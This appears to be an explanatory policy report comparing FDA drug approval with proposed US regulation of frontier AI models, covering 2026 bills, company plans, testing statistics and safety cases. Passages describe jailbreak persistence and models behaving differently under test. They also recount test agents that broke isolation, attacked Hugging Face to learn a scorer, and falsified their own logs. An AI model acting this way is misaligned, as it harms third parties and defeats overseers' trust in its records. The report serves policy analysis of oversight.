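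Monitoring during training can also reveal sudden jumps in ability. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a regulator could have these tested. If abilities rise steadily and roughly as the developer forecast, there is some reason to trust the forecast for the finished model. There is less reason to trust it if an ability appears suddenly between two checkpoints. *Certified Safe* recommends these interim tests for any system of frontier regulation, whether or not it includes approval.

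*Certified Safe* gives several reasons why approval could work for AI. Developers build frontier models in a fairly standard sequence of steps, so a regulator would know at which points to require approval. Few companies can afford to train such models, so there would be few applications to review. Developers also know far more about their models than the government does, and compulsory tests would narrow that gap.

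The paper also relies on the FAA's safety record, which it gives as two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. Since then, a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, though it had little to do with how the FAA certifies aircraft. A count of American deaths also mostly leaves out two crashes that were closely tied to certification, those of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX and delegated much of the checking to Boeing's employees, without fully understanding the flight-control software that caused both crashes. AI regulators would depend on developers' expertise at least as much as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

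The aviation comparison also has a deeper weakness, which is that nobody has a list of the properties that make an AI model safe. The FAA's engineers know quite well which properties keep an aircraft in the air, because the agency's requirements come from a century of accidents and investigations. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this difference, and much of it concerns what governments and researchers would have to do first.

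### What *Certified Safe* says must exist first

The paper calls some of this work urgent because approval would fail without it and it will take years. Researchers, companies and agencies need better evaluations, since a requirement is useless if no experiment can reliably show that a model meets it. Policymakers need to start specifying what makes a model ready for release, in terms precise enough to test and broad enough to cover every serious danger. The two tasks depend on each other. A legislator can require a model to remain under human control, but an agency cannot use that requirement to decide an application until someone devises a test for it.

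The third urgent task is tracking computing power. An approval rule depends on the regulator knowing who is training large models, and a developer could evade it by training in secret or using a finished model internally without permission. Unlike a drug company, which cannot make much money from a medicine it hides, an AI company can get a lot of value from a hidden model, for instance by using it to write software or design the next model.

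Other preparations can wait until approval is about to start. Employees who report violations would need protection, which California's SB 53 has since given to some of them. The regulator would hold details of every leading company's unreleased models and would have to keep them secret. *Certified Safe* also recommends research into ways to keep the cost of compliance down, and into a better measure than computing power for deciding which models need review.

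By late 2026, progress on the list was uneven. Developers and CAISI ran many more evaluations than in 2024, but some of the most important properties still had no agreed measure, as Khan's finding about loss of control shows. A regulator that opened in January 2027 could run a *Certified Safe* process for cyberattacks or biological weapons using imperfect tests, but it would have to rely on judgment when assessing models for loss of control.

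### The companies' plans of 2026

By 2026, people in Washington were again making the comparison with drugs, including Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump. OpenAI's June plan would make CAISI's tests compulsory without letting the agency block a model, which is much weaker than the licence Altman had requested three years earlier. Khan points out that the testing requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Under the plan, developers would remain liable for severe harm. Khan notes that OpenAI states this as a single principle, so lawmakers would still have to turn it into a workable standard.

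In *Check Before Launch*, the centre-left think tank Third Way argues for mandatory vetting before release and calls CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessments. That budget is about three and a half times what a company pays the FDA to review a single drug application. Third Way would let either CAISI or private verifiers do the vetting, but says both options need a properly funded CAISI.

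Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more than OpenAI did. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than legislation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory tests for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Quartz (2026) adds that he compared AI with cars, aviation and pharmaceuticals, and that Anthropic's framework would tie penalties to a company's worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations.

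Anthropic then gave members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would examine companies and models periodically and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

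An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft represented the framework the company had promoted since June. The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the leading House bill and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. His argument has some merit, because the White House did not have to predict 50 casualties before it used export controls against Fable and Mythos in June, and a law that listed the only permitted grounds for blocking a model might rule out such orders. Someone worried about political interference could see that limit as an advantage.

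The October draft reverses the burden of proof used in drug law. The FDA can refuse a drug because safety data are missing, but under the draft the government could block a model only if it had grounds to believe that disaster was both foreseeable and close.

In November, Amodei outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could stop a training run it judged too risky. Amodei also suggested a delay of roughly two to three months before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build its successor. Drug approval has no such delay, since a medicine does not speed up the discovery of the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

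### The bills in Congress in December 2026

Congressional drafts changed quickly over the same months. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws. By early December, three detailed proposals were public, and none would override stronger state laws.

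**The FRONTIER Act** is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four others on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It took the parts on frontier models from a 269-page discussion draft, which had appeared seven weeks earlier according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

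The July version would require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deployed a new model, and to report serious safety incidents to an under secretary of commerce. Larger developers would also have to report catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation could therefore cost $30 million, ten times the maximum penalty for a violation in New York or Illinois.

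The act would also license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to examine the largest developers, but it would not require a licence for models. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, these bodies would assess a developer's own safety framework, and the Commerce Department would step in only when catastrophe was imminent. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that these could cover internal use. The July version barred states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reports for frontier models.

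LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since proposed a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision has no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte has not formally joined it, although he and Trahan are still talking.

**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who released an outline on 19 November and the text on 2 December. Maloy is its only Republican backer. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that AI companies "write their own rules" and promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

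Hashim and colleagues write that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

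The secretary would get the emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given the speed of AI progress. But a new agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and *Certified Safe* suggests that some of the science behind those standards might not be ready even then.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and independent verification organisations would carry out the tests. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would formalise an existing practice. OpenAI, for example, held back the general launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the administration cleared it in July. The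 Center for American Progress treats that episode as government approval in practice.

The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts both use private verifiers, whereas under the FDA's practice the company runs the trials and government staff reanalyse the data. Verifiers could be more independent than a company's own researchers. But if developers can choose and pay them, as Anthropic's October draft would allow, a verifier known to be strict may lose business. The FDA's user fees do not create that pressure, because a drug company unhappy with its reviewers has no other agency to go to.

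None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

### How closely the proposals resemble drug approval

Under the MONITOR Act, *Certified Safe* and Tutt's agency, a developer that hears nothing from the regulator must wait, which is the central feature of drug approval. Marcus's proposal shares this feature, though it was only a few sentences long. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 would have been at least as restrictive, but it would have restricted the company's activity as much as its products.

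The SAFE AI Act is harder to compare with the FDA. Developers would have to meet federal standards, and the government could veto a release, but Hashim and colleagues do not describe a rule requiring explicit approval for every model. This is a little like the 1938 drug law, which let a company sell a new drug unless the FDA objected. But the Act would reach further than the FDA does today, because it would also cover internal use and the pace of research.

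The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft copy a smaller part of drug regulation. Their blocking powers resemble the health secretary's power to suspend a drug that poses an imminent danger. That power is valuable, but the government rarely needs it for drugs because the approval process keeps most dangerous ones off the market. OpenAI's plan is closer to compulsory testing than to approval.

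As supporters and reporters describe them, even the strictest 2026 bills deal only with danger. Tutt, by contrast, wanted proof of effectiveness, and Marcus wanted benefits weighed against harms. A regulator with no measure of benefit has to decide how much risk is acceptable without weighing it against anything, which the FDA almost never does. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell have questioned whether approval regulation can suit AI at all.

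Appeals get little attention in most of the proposals. Under general administrative law, companies can challenge most final decisions of a federal agency in court unless Congress provides otherwise, so a developer whose model was refused could normally sue. But a judge would find the refusal hard to review if the statute said only that the model must not be too dangerous. In the table, "general court review" means this default right to sue.

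| Proposal | Trigger | Checkpoint | Evidence | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval, for comparison | Any new drug | Before human trials and before sale | Company's controlled trials, reanalysed by staff | FDA | Hearing, then federal court of appeals |
| Tutt | Complex or dangerous algorithms | Before sale | Trials of safety and effectiveness | New federal agency | General court review |
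| Marcus, 2023 | Very wide release | Before wide release, then monitoring | Case that benefits outweigh harms | FDA-like reviewer | General court review |
| Altman, 2023 | Work above a set level of capability | Licence, which the agency can revoke | Dangerous-capability tests and independent audits | New federal agency | General court review |
| Stein and Dunlop | Novel, high-risk foundation models | Several gates, before and after release | Developer's proof, with direct access for evaluators | Regulator | Would depend on the country |
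| *Certified Safe* | Planned training above a computing threshold | Before training, during it and before release | Agreed experiments for each requirement | Federal regulator | General court review |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Frontier models | Before release | CAISI's tests | Developer | No refusal to appeal |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Frontier developers and models | Periodic evaluation | Registered evaluators' reports | Commerce Department, for imminent disasters only | General court review |
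| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier developers | Training, and use of a model to build its successor | Risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies | Government | General court review |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Report by the time of release; emergency orders | Developer's reports, checked by licensed verifiers | Developer, unless the commerce secretary intervenes | General court review |
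| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Before internal or external deployment | Government tests against federal standards | Commerce secretary can block | Sponsors promise due process; general court review |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Before release | Tests by independent verifiers | New Commerce Department regulator | General court review |

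## Do the methods of drug approval work on AI models?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over drugs, doubts that the agency's methods would suit AI as the industry now stands. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain that testing and the regulator's power to veto a product reinforce each other. A firm tests more when it faces a demanding regulator, and a firm with other products in development has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

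Carpenter and Ezell argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that AI meets only in part.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A molecule that stays the same | Developers and users keep altering the model |
| Identifiable firms | Patents and trial filings name the sponsor | The leading developers are well known, but many firms that adapt their models are not |
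| Measurable risks | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | No agreed list of harms, and few reliable probabilities |
| Visible testing | Hospitals and outside statisticians take part in trials | Companies do much of it privately and keep uneven records |
| Visible development and sale | Insurers seldom pay for unlisted drugs | Secret internal use and foreign models can escape the regulator |

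They consider two obstacles the most serious: the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development, and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. They stress that they have not shown approval to be impossible, since policy or changes in the industry could supply the missing conditions.

### What the approval would cover

If a drug company changes a molecule, it has a new drug and needs a new approval. AI developers change their models all the time. They can fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or connect it to software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks as an agent. Carpenter and Ezell point out that any of these changes can alter the risk, so it is hard to say when a model has become a new product. Evidence is also harder to combine than it is for a pill, because reports about one model may concern many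 customised versions of it.

The FDA has dealt with a milder version of this problem in medical software. It began accepting "predetermined change control plans" as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In such a plan, the maker lists the updates it expects to make and explains how it will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again. A frontier developer could work under a similar plan, releasing routine updates after an agreed set of tests and undergoing a full review only if, for example, a new version scored much higher on a test of cyberattack skills.

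This is a good answer as long as the developer controls the changes. It can cover customers who fine-tune a model through the developer's own service, because the developer can retest the result, but not a company that downloads open weights and builds its own agent. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators might want to approve some actions by these downstream companies too, but they usually have less money and expertise than the original developer and know less about the model.

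### Effectiveness without a stated use

A regulator cannot easily test whether a general-purpose model is effective, because the model has no single stated use. One customer uses it to summarise contracts and another to look for flaws in software, and it may do one job well and the other badly.

The FDA tolerates off-label prescribing, in which doctors choose to use drugs for purposes the agency has never assessed. Carpenter and Ezell note that professional standards and the threat of lawsuits restrain these doctors. Most people use chatbots without anyone of comparable training deciding which uses are appropriate.

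The 2026 bills mostly avoid the problem by considering only danger. That is reasonable for help with biological weapons, where a regulator could set a limit without first assessing the model's usefulness for other tasks. It works less well for cybersecurity, because the skill attackers use to find flaws also helps defenders find and repair them, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos to infrastructure companies first. A regulator that considered only danger would penalize a model for the ability that defenders most need.

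The other option is to assess a particular product with a stated purpose, which is what the FDA itself envisions for medicine.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to produce open-ended output such as text. No device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. The paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and the agency left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. The FDA accepted comments until 19 October.

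The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis would show how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other how much harm a wrong output could do. The agency could then ask for more evidence about the riskier functions.

To assess devices before sale, the agency is considering an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Doctors pass examinations, practise under supervision and face further checks during their careers. The device's examination would be a set of benchmarks, which are fixed tests that evaluators can reuse. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these would test whether the device avoids dangerous behaviour, can do its clinical job, and can still do it when patients and settings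 vary. Devices that act as agents would face additional tests.

The next step would be "clinical confirmation", in realistic conditions or actual use. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists options that include running the device on past patients' data, running it in the background of a real clinic, and conducting a full prospective study. After the device went on sale, its maker might have to repeat the benchmarks periodically and have independent clinicians review samples of its output.

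The agency also asked what a device should be compared with, and suggested a panel of qualified clinicians or the median clinician in practice. A device might do better than the median clinician but worse than the panel. A third option is the care a patient would get without the device. By that standard, a mediocre device could be worth approving for people who would otherwise wait months for a specialist.

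The FDA would assess the finished device, not the foundation model inside it, because instructions, data sources, safeguards and the user interface all affect how the device performs. The model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file about the model, and device makers could refer to it in their own submissions. Assessing the device gives the regulator a specific product and use to review. But a review of a device that reads X-rays would not examine whether the model inside it could also help someone attack a power grid. The approach therefore suits applications of AI much better than the frontier models that Congress is debating.

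The comparison with doctors also has limits. An exam for doctors covers a small sample of what they need to know, and it works partly because people who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones. AI models that answer hard questions are more likely than people to fail easy ones. A faulty update to an AI device can also affect every hospital that uses it, while an incompetent doctor harms only their own patients.

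Lenz mainly criticises the paper for not discussing how makers should work out the requirements behind a pass mark, which arguably has to come before any discussion of test methods. The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the device centre has been reluctant to do this in practice, although its guidance already allows it. Carpenter and Ezell's account of drugs gives a reason for caution. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies.

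Formal guidance could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an "action plan" in 2021, and that the main guidance documents came years after that.

### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Suppose testers send a model 10,000 requests and never get a dangerous answer. Let *p* be the true probability that the model gives such an answer to any one request. If the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

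(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Over a billion uses, that rate would mean 300,000 dangerous answers. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 300,000. Lowering the limit to 1,000 failures in a billion uses would take 3 million tests without a failure, and lowering it to one would take 3 billion.

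Drug trials miss rare side effects for the same reason. The FDA can tolerate that because a side effect usually harms one patient at a time and may show up in surveillance after the drug is on sale. People use a popular AI model far more often than patients take most drugs, and one bad answer could contribute to many deaths. A test question costs much less than a patient in a trial, though, and developers can automate millions of short tests. This is much harder when a test takes an agent several hours or when only an expert can tell whether an answer is dangerous.

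Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should change an observer's estimate of a model's failure rate. In one example, the observer initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. After 520 clean tests, the size of one well-known set of harmful requests, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. Existing tests can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. If the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean tests would not halve its odds.

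These calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of later use, which is not true when people attack the model. Someone who wants a dangerous answer will rephrase the question, split it into harmless-looking parts and keep trying. Even random attempts can succeed if there are enough of them. If the true failure rate is 0.03%, a program that makes 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked and publish it for others. The average failure rate across ordinary users is almost no help in predicting how often the model will fail for people who have that wording.

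A model that behaves differently during tests breaks the assumption in another way. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may similarly encourage a model to behave well in tests and differently in use. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards good behaviour only in the situations that trainers observe. Drugs do not pose this problem, because their effects on the body do not depend on whether a regulator is watching.

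Better tests can answer some of these objections. Kaur shows that the quality of a test can matter far more than its length. Suppose skilled testers can get dangerous behaviour out of 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the model would fail at most once in 1,000 requests, one unsuccessful attempt by such a team is as strong evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean results from an ordinary set of test questions. These rates are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones for most testing teams. A regulator could estimate them by training models with hidden flaws and checking how often testers find the flaws.

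Researchers can also estimate the risk of an unwanted output even if it never appears in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that each test request will produce the output, and extrapolates from the highest probabilities to predict failures in a much larger number of uses. This can make a limited test more informative, but it still depends on the test requests resembling the later ones. It helps more against rare accidents than against a determined attacker or a model that can recognise the test.

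### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from another organisation investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

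METR acknowledges that OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The exact counts may therefore be a little off, but OpenAI's own account matches METR's on the main events.

A rule that applied only to releases would have missed most of this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. The agents also had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This is the company's judgment of its own safeguards,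 made in hindsight, but if it is correct, a regulator reviewing the finished product would have seen something safer than what the company was running internally.

Other developers have had similar accidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during tests before deployment. OpenAI has also described incidents during cyberattack tests run by outside evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. A law requiring more testing before release would lead to more tests of this kind, so it would also need rules for running them safely.

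The investigation raises a further problem for a regulator that relies on test records, because an AI agent may falsify the records of its own behaviour. Drug companies have sometimes hidden unfavourable trial results, but a drug cannot alter them. The agents in the investigation looked for ways to falsify the logs of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

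A defender of the FDA model can fairly reply that drug regulation also begins long before sale, and that an AI regulator could also start early, using the Training Authorization in *Certified Safe* or a permit for especially dangerous tests.

But a permit might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI traces the first improper messages between agents to a training run in May. One of its teams noticed some of this activity later that month, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in July did not know how significant the activity was. A permit based on the company's plans would probably have recorded that the agents were isolated from one another and from the internet, as the company intended. An inspector would have had to examine the running system to discover that they were not, and would have needed the authority to stop it.

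Release is still a sensible time to check for the risk of misuse by customers, who mostly cannot misuse a model until they have access to it. Checks for the risks of accidents inside the company and theft of the weights have to start earlier and continue during training and testing.

### Withdrawing a model after release

The FDA can approve a drug on imperfect evidence partly because it can withdraw the drug later. A hosted model is even easier to withdraw, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable and Mythos showed. A regulator could reasonably approve a hosted model on less evidence if the developer monitored its use and could shut it down quickly.

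A regulator could not approve an open-weight model on limited evidence and rely on withdrawing it later, because no order can reach every copy. The evidence before release would have to cover everything that people might do with the weights afterwards. Testers would need to remove the safeguards themselves and train the model on dangerous material, since some users will do the same. They would also have to allow for future improvements in the software around the model, which might make the same weights much more capable two years later but cannot be tested today.

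There are partial remedies. Carpenter and Ezell mention research on models that resist harmful retraining, but consider it an open question how much this will help. The government could order websites and cloud companies to stop offering a dangerous model, which would reduce casual use but wouldn't stop anyone who had kept a copy. A regulator could also require a developer to offer a model as a hosted service for some months before publishing its weights, which is irreversible. That would provide evidence from real use, but little evidence of what altered copies could do.

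Because the release of open weights is harder to reverse, a drug-style rule would have to be stricter for them than for a hosted service, even if the two models were identical. This would put a heavy burden on developers who publish their weights, and a refusal by a US regulator would not bind developers in other countries. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs because the harms can spread across borders. They offer Europe as an encouraging precedent, since its drug approval standards were once weaker than American ones but later moved towards them instead of causing American standards to fall.

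### When approval could become workable

Approval is easier to enforce if only a few firms can build the product. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an early draft of the argument, adds that AI companies and their models might come to monitor one another. Large training runs use so much computing power that the cloud companies supplying it can often notice them. High costs and visible data centres would make licensing fairly practical today. But if algorithms keep getting more efficient, or if cheap fine-tuning can make a small model dangerous, the rule will need to cover many more organisations, and the regulator will find it harder to identify them.

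Carpenter and Ezell expect governments to start with lighter rules and learn from them. Regulators can learn from registration, incident reports and voluntary tests which harms occur and which measurements predict them. Drug law developed in roughly this way, from a ban on mislabelled drugs in 1906 to a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, and it relied on advances in pharmacology and statistics that happened largely outside the FDA. Several American states have adopted reporting rules for frontier developers since Carpenter and Ezell wrote, so some of this learning has begun.

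They also identify the main weakness of their proposal, which is that the worst harms may be hard to recover from. Thalidomide injured thousands of children and led to a better law. A government may not get a second chance after a large enough AI disaster, and 56 years is a long time to wait for the right rules. Incremental learning therefore suits frequent, limited harms better than the catastrophes that most supporters of an FDA for AI have in mind. The risk of catastrophe does not make the missing tests appear any sooner, but it suggests that an agency might need emergency powers before it knows how to run a full approval system.

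### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of each model. Companies change more slowly than models. A rule for a company can also cover its unreleased models, its security against theft and how it runs dangerous tests, and the regulator doesn't have to decide whether a fine-tuned version counts as a new model.

Banks are already supervised this way at full scale. Carpenter and Ezell write that US regulators collect hundreds or thousands of figures from each bank every quarter, and that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Frontier AI would need far fewer examiners because there are few companies. They could read incident logs, interview staff and check whether the safeguards described in a safety framework exist. After the warning signs of May 2026, an examiner inside OpenAI might have asked why agents that were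 supposed to be isolated were leaving one another messages. The SAFE AI Act draft and Amodei's November plan both borrow from this approach by placing evaluators inside companies.

Supervision also has weaknesses. A well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and so may a small company below the spending threshold. Supervision would not reach people who download a model's weights and alter them. Examiners who spend years with the same few companies may start to see things as those companies do. Despite their access, bank supervisors missed the danger before the 2008 financial crisis. Carpenter and Ezell note that the stress tests of the time did not include a large enough fall in house prices, and AI examiners could likewise fail to imagine the accident that eventually happens.

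A government could combine approval with supervision. The FDA both approves drugs and inspects the factories that make them. An AI regulator could likewise supervise the large developers continuously and require approval only for the riskiest releases, especially those with open weights.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states the main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, and a reviewer looks for gaps. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. Drug law mainly requires evidence from controlled trials, whereas a safety case lets the developer choose the evidence and explain why it is enough. This makes safety cases more suitable for a field like AI that has no standard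 trial.

In a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen described four kinds of argument that a model is safe. A developer might argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe even if it tries, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well although it could do harm. It might also rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust. The first argument is the simplest to test, but it stops holding as models grow more capable.

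A safety case for the kind of cyberattack test that OpenAI ran in July would mainly claim that the agents will not damage anyone else's systems. That claim might rest on others: that the agents cannot reach the internet, that they cannot communicate, and that staff would notice and stop a breach within minutes. A reviewer could ask what evidence supports each claim and whether anyone has tried to break the isolation. OpenAI would have had to write down its assumptions, and the activity in May would have contradicted at least two of them, though the flaw might still have gone unnoticed.

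A safety case can also combine several kinds of evidence, such as tests, inspections of the model's internals, and monitoring. Kaur warns against simply adding them up. If a model follows the same strategy whenever it detects a test, the results of five sets of tests may all be misleading in the same way, and together they can reveal little more than one set would. Evidence from a different source, such as a study of what the model computes internally, may then add more than another large set of questions.

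Someone must still decide whether a safety case is good enough. A company can write one for its own managers, or a regulator can require one and refuse permission if the argument fails. Such a regulator would have a veto like the FDA's, but would base its decision on a safety case instead of a clinical trial.

The main danger with a safety case is that the people writing it start by assuming the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had missed the hazards that probably caused the fire. AI developers would write their safety cases under commercial pressure, about systems they understand less well than engineers understand aircraft. Reviewers would need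 enough time and expertise to look for missing hazards themselves, and access to the model to test the developer's claims.

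## What would approval cost in delay, competition and free speech?

Reviewers need time to search for overlooked hazards, and critics of approval argue that the wait would do more harm than the hazards. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) appeared after Kevin Hassett said that the Trump administration might hold back advanced models until they had been "proven safe", as the FDA does with drugs. R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), by the same writers, opposed licensing soon after Altman asked the Senate for it. They expect an AI regulator to copy the FDA's excessive caution, shelter the largest companies and restrict speech.

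### What delay has cost in medicine

The 2026 essay begins with the claim that thousands of people died each year because beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, reached the United States late. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) shows how people arrive at such numbers. In 1981 a trial found that the beta blocker timolol prevented deaths among heart attack survivors. The FDA estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year, and it approved this use seven months after the trial appeared. At that rate, some 4,000 to 5,800 people who might have lived died during the wait. Gieringer also gives a much larger figure, 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, by counting from 1974, when doctors first had clinical evidence of the benefit.

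The smaller figure is based on the assumption that every eligible patient would have received timolol at once, which never happens, but it multiplies a measured benefit by a known delay. The larger one depends on hindsight about which early studies would hold up. Gieringer also concedes that doctors could have prescribed propranolol, a similar drug already on the American market, although they were usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses.

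Waiting spared Americans some harm too. *Deadly Overcaution*, published around 1990 by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, recounts an argument between Donald Kennedy, a former FDA head, and the pharmacologist William Wardell. Kennedy defended the delay because some beta blockers might cause tumours. Wardell answered that one of them, practolol, could be saving 10,000 lives a year. By then practolol had injured patients in Britain, and Gieringer lists about 1,000 claims. If Wardell's estimate was roughly right, the delay still did far more harm than it prevented.

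We can't tell from one class of drugs whether the whole system does more harm than good. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to answer that question for the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs effective. American companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. Projected forward, the model gave 41 a year, so Peltzman attributed the loss of 25 new drugs a year to the law.

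Fewer drugs might be a good thing if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman therefore used sales to estimate how much buyers valued new drugs before and after the law, and checked the results against experts' ratings. He found that patients lost much more in benefits from good drugs than they saved by not buying bad ones. The net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

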